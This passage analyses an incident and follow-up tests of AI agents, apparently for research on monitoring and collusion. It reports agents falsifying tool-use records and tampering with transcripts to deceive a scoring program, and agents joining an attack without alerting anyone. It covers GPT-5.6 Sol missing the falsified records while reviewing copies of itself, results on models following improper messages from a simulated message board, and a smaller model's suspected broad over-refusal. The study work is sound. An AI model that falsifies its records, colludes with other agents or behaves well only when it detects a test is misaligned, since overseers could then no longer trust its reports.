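In about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96, the agents also falsified records of their use of software tools. The investigators found only small, obvious trials but could not rule out subtler cases. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They aimed to deceive the scoring program, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts, and seldom reasoned about deceiving people.

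This matters for monitoring because even an honest monitor can reach the wrong verdict if the record it reads is false. However, the agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning, and they often discussed their actions openly in it. A monitor that read the reasoning would have had plenty of evidence.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues describe only one that refused to take part at all. Another continued but held back from some damaging actions, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it saw it as social engineering. Only three to six agents considered alerting people, and none did. Their reasons included that reporting wasn't their task and that they saw no easy way to do it.

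None of these agents was working as a monitor. An agent that ignores wrongdoing because reporting is not its job might report it readily if given that job and a simple way to do it. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents will help one another break rules than that a monitor would cover for a policy.

The investigation itself was more like monitoring. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using about $400,000 of computing credits. The agents Sol reviewed included copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They noticed no lies but could not rule out deliberate deception.

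The same model had missed the falsified records in an early search for deception. The investigators found them on their third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts instead of 285 and searched specifically for tampering. The smaller sample and less specific question are enough to explain the miss without collusion, but the miss also shows how easily a weak search can produce a reassuring result. Having a model from another developer read the same transcripts would help test whether Sol had been lenient.

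### Restraint or recognition?

OpenAI has since tested whether newer models try to contact other agents. On problems very similar to those in the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and about contacting them in 43% of sampled runs. The newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%.

In a second test, the model had a browsing task but no internet connection. It could find a simulated message board with posts urging it to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. The table covers the runs in which each model found the board.

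| Model | Tried to communicate | Followed the improper messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's newer training made the models less inclined to cooperate with strangers against their users' wishes. If so, a more capable model can be less prone to at least one kind of misbehaviour related to collusion. The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI repeatedly revised the second test to provoke misbehaviour, and if it used Sol's responses to do so, the test may be better at exposing Sol's weaknesses than Astra's.

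The other explanation is that the newer models recognised the tests. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested least often, GPT-6 Sol more often and Astra most often, which is the order this explanation predicts. But better training would produce the same order if Astra had benefited from it most.

GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the GPT-6 models, never followed the improper messages either. This counts against the second explanation if smaller models are worse at recognising tests. But Luna may instead be more cautious, since OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's good results in other safety tests reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests.

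The comparison of what Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did is more reliable than the comparison of their written reasoning. Astra generally writes down less of its reasoning than Sol does, which could contribute to the drop from 43% to under 4% in the written reasoning but cannot explain the drop from 52% to 0% in what the models did.

OpenAI also looked for reasoning that linked good behaviour to being watched. Astra showed more of this reasoning than Sol in some tests and less in others, so the results do not clearly favour either explanation.

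A model that recognises a test does not always behave well. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew that a program would score them and believed it would read their transcripts, so many tried to tamper with the transcripts. A model trained differently might respond to the same belief by following the rules.

Neither test covers the situation closest to monitor collusion. OpenAI noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user in the same coding software communicated with one another, but its published measurements don't cover this. A policy and its monitor may have much more in common than an agent has with strangers on a board.

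A developer could test the two explanations by repeating the message board experiment at several levels of realism. If Astra behaves well only because it recognises the test, it should follow more of the improper messages as the board becomes harder to tell from a real one. If it still follows almost none of them when it can only guess which board is real, a lower propensity is the more likely explanation.
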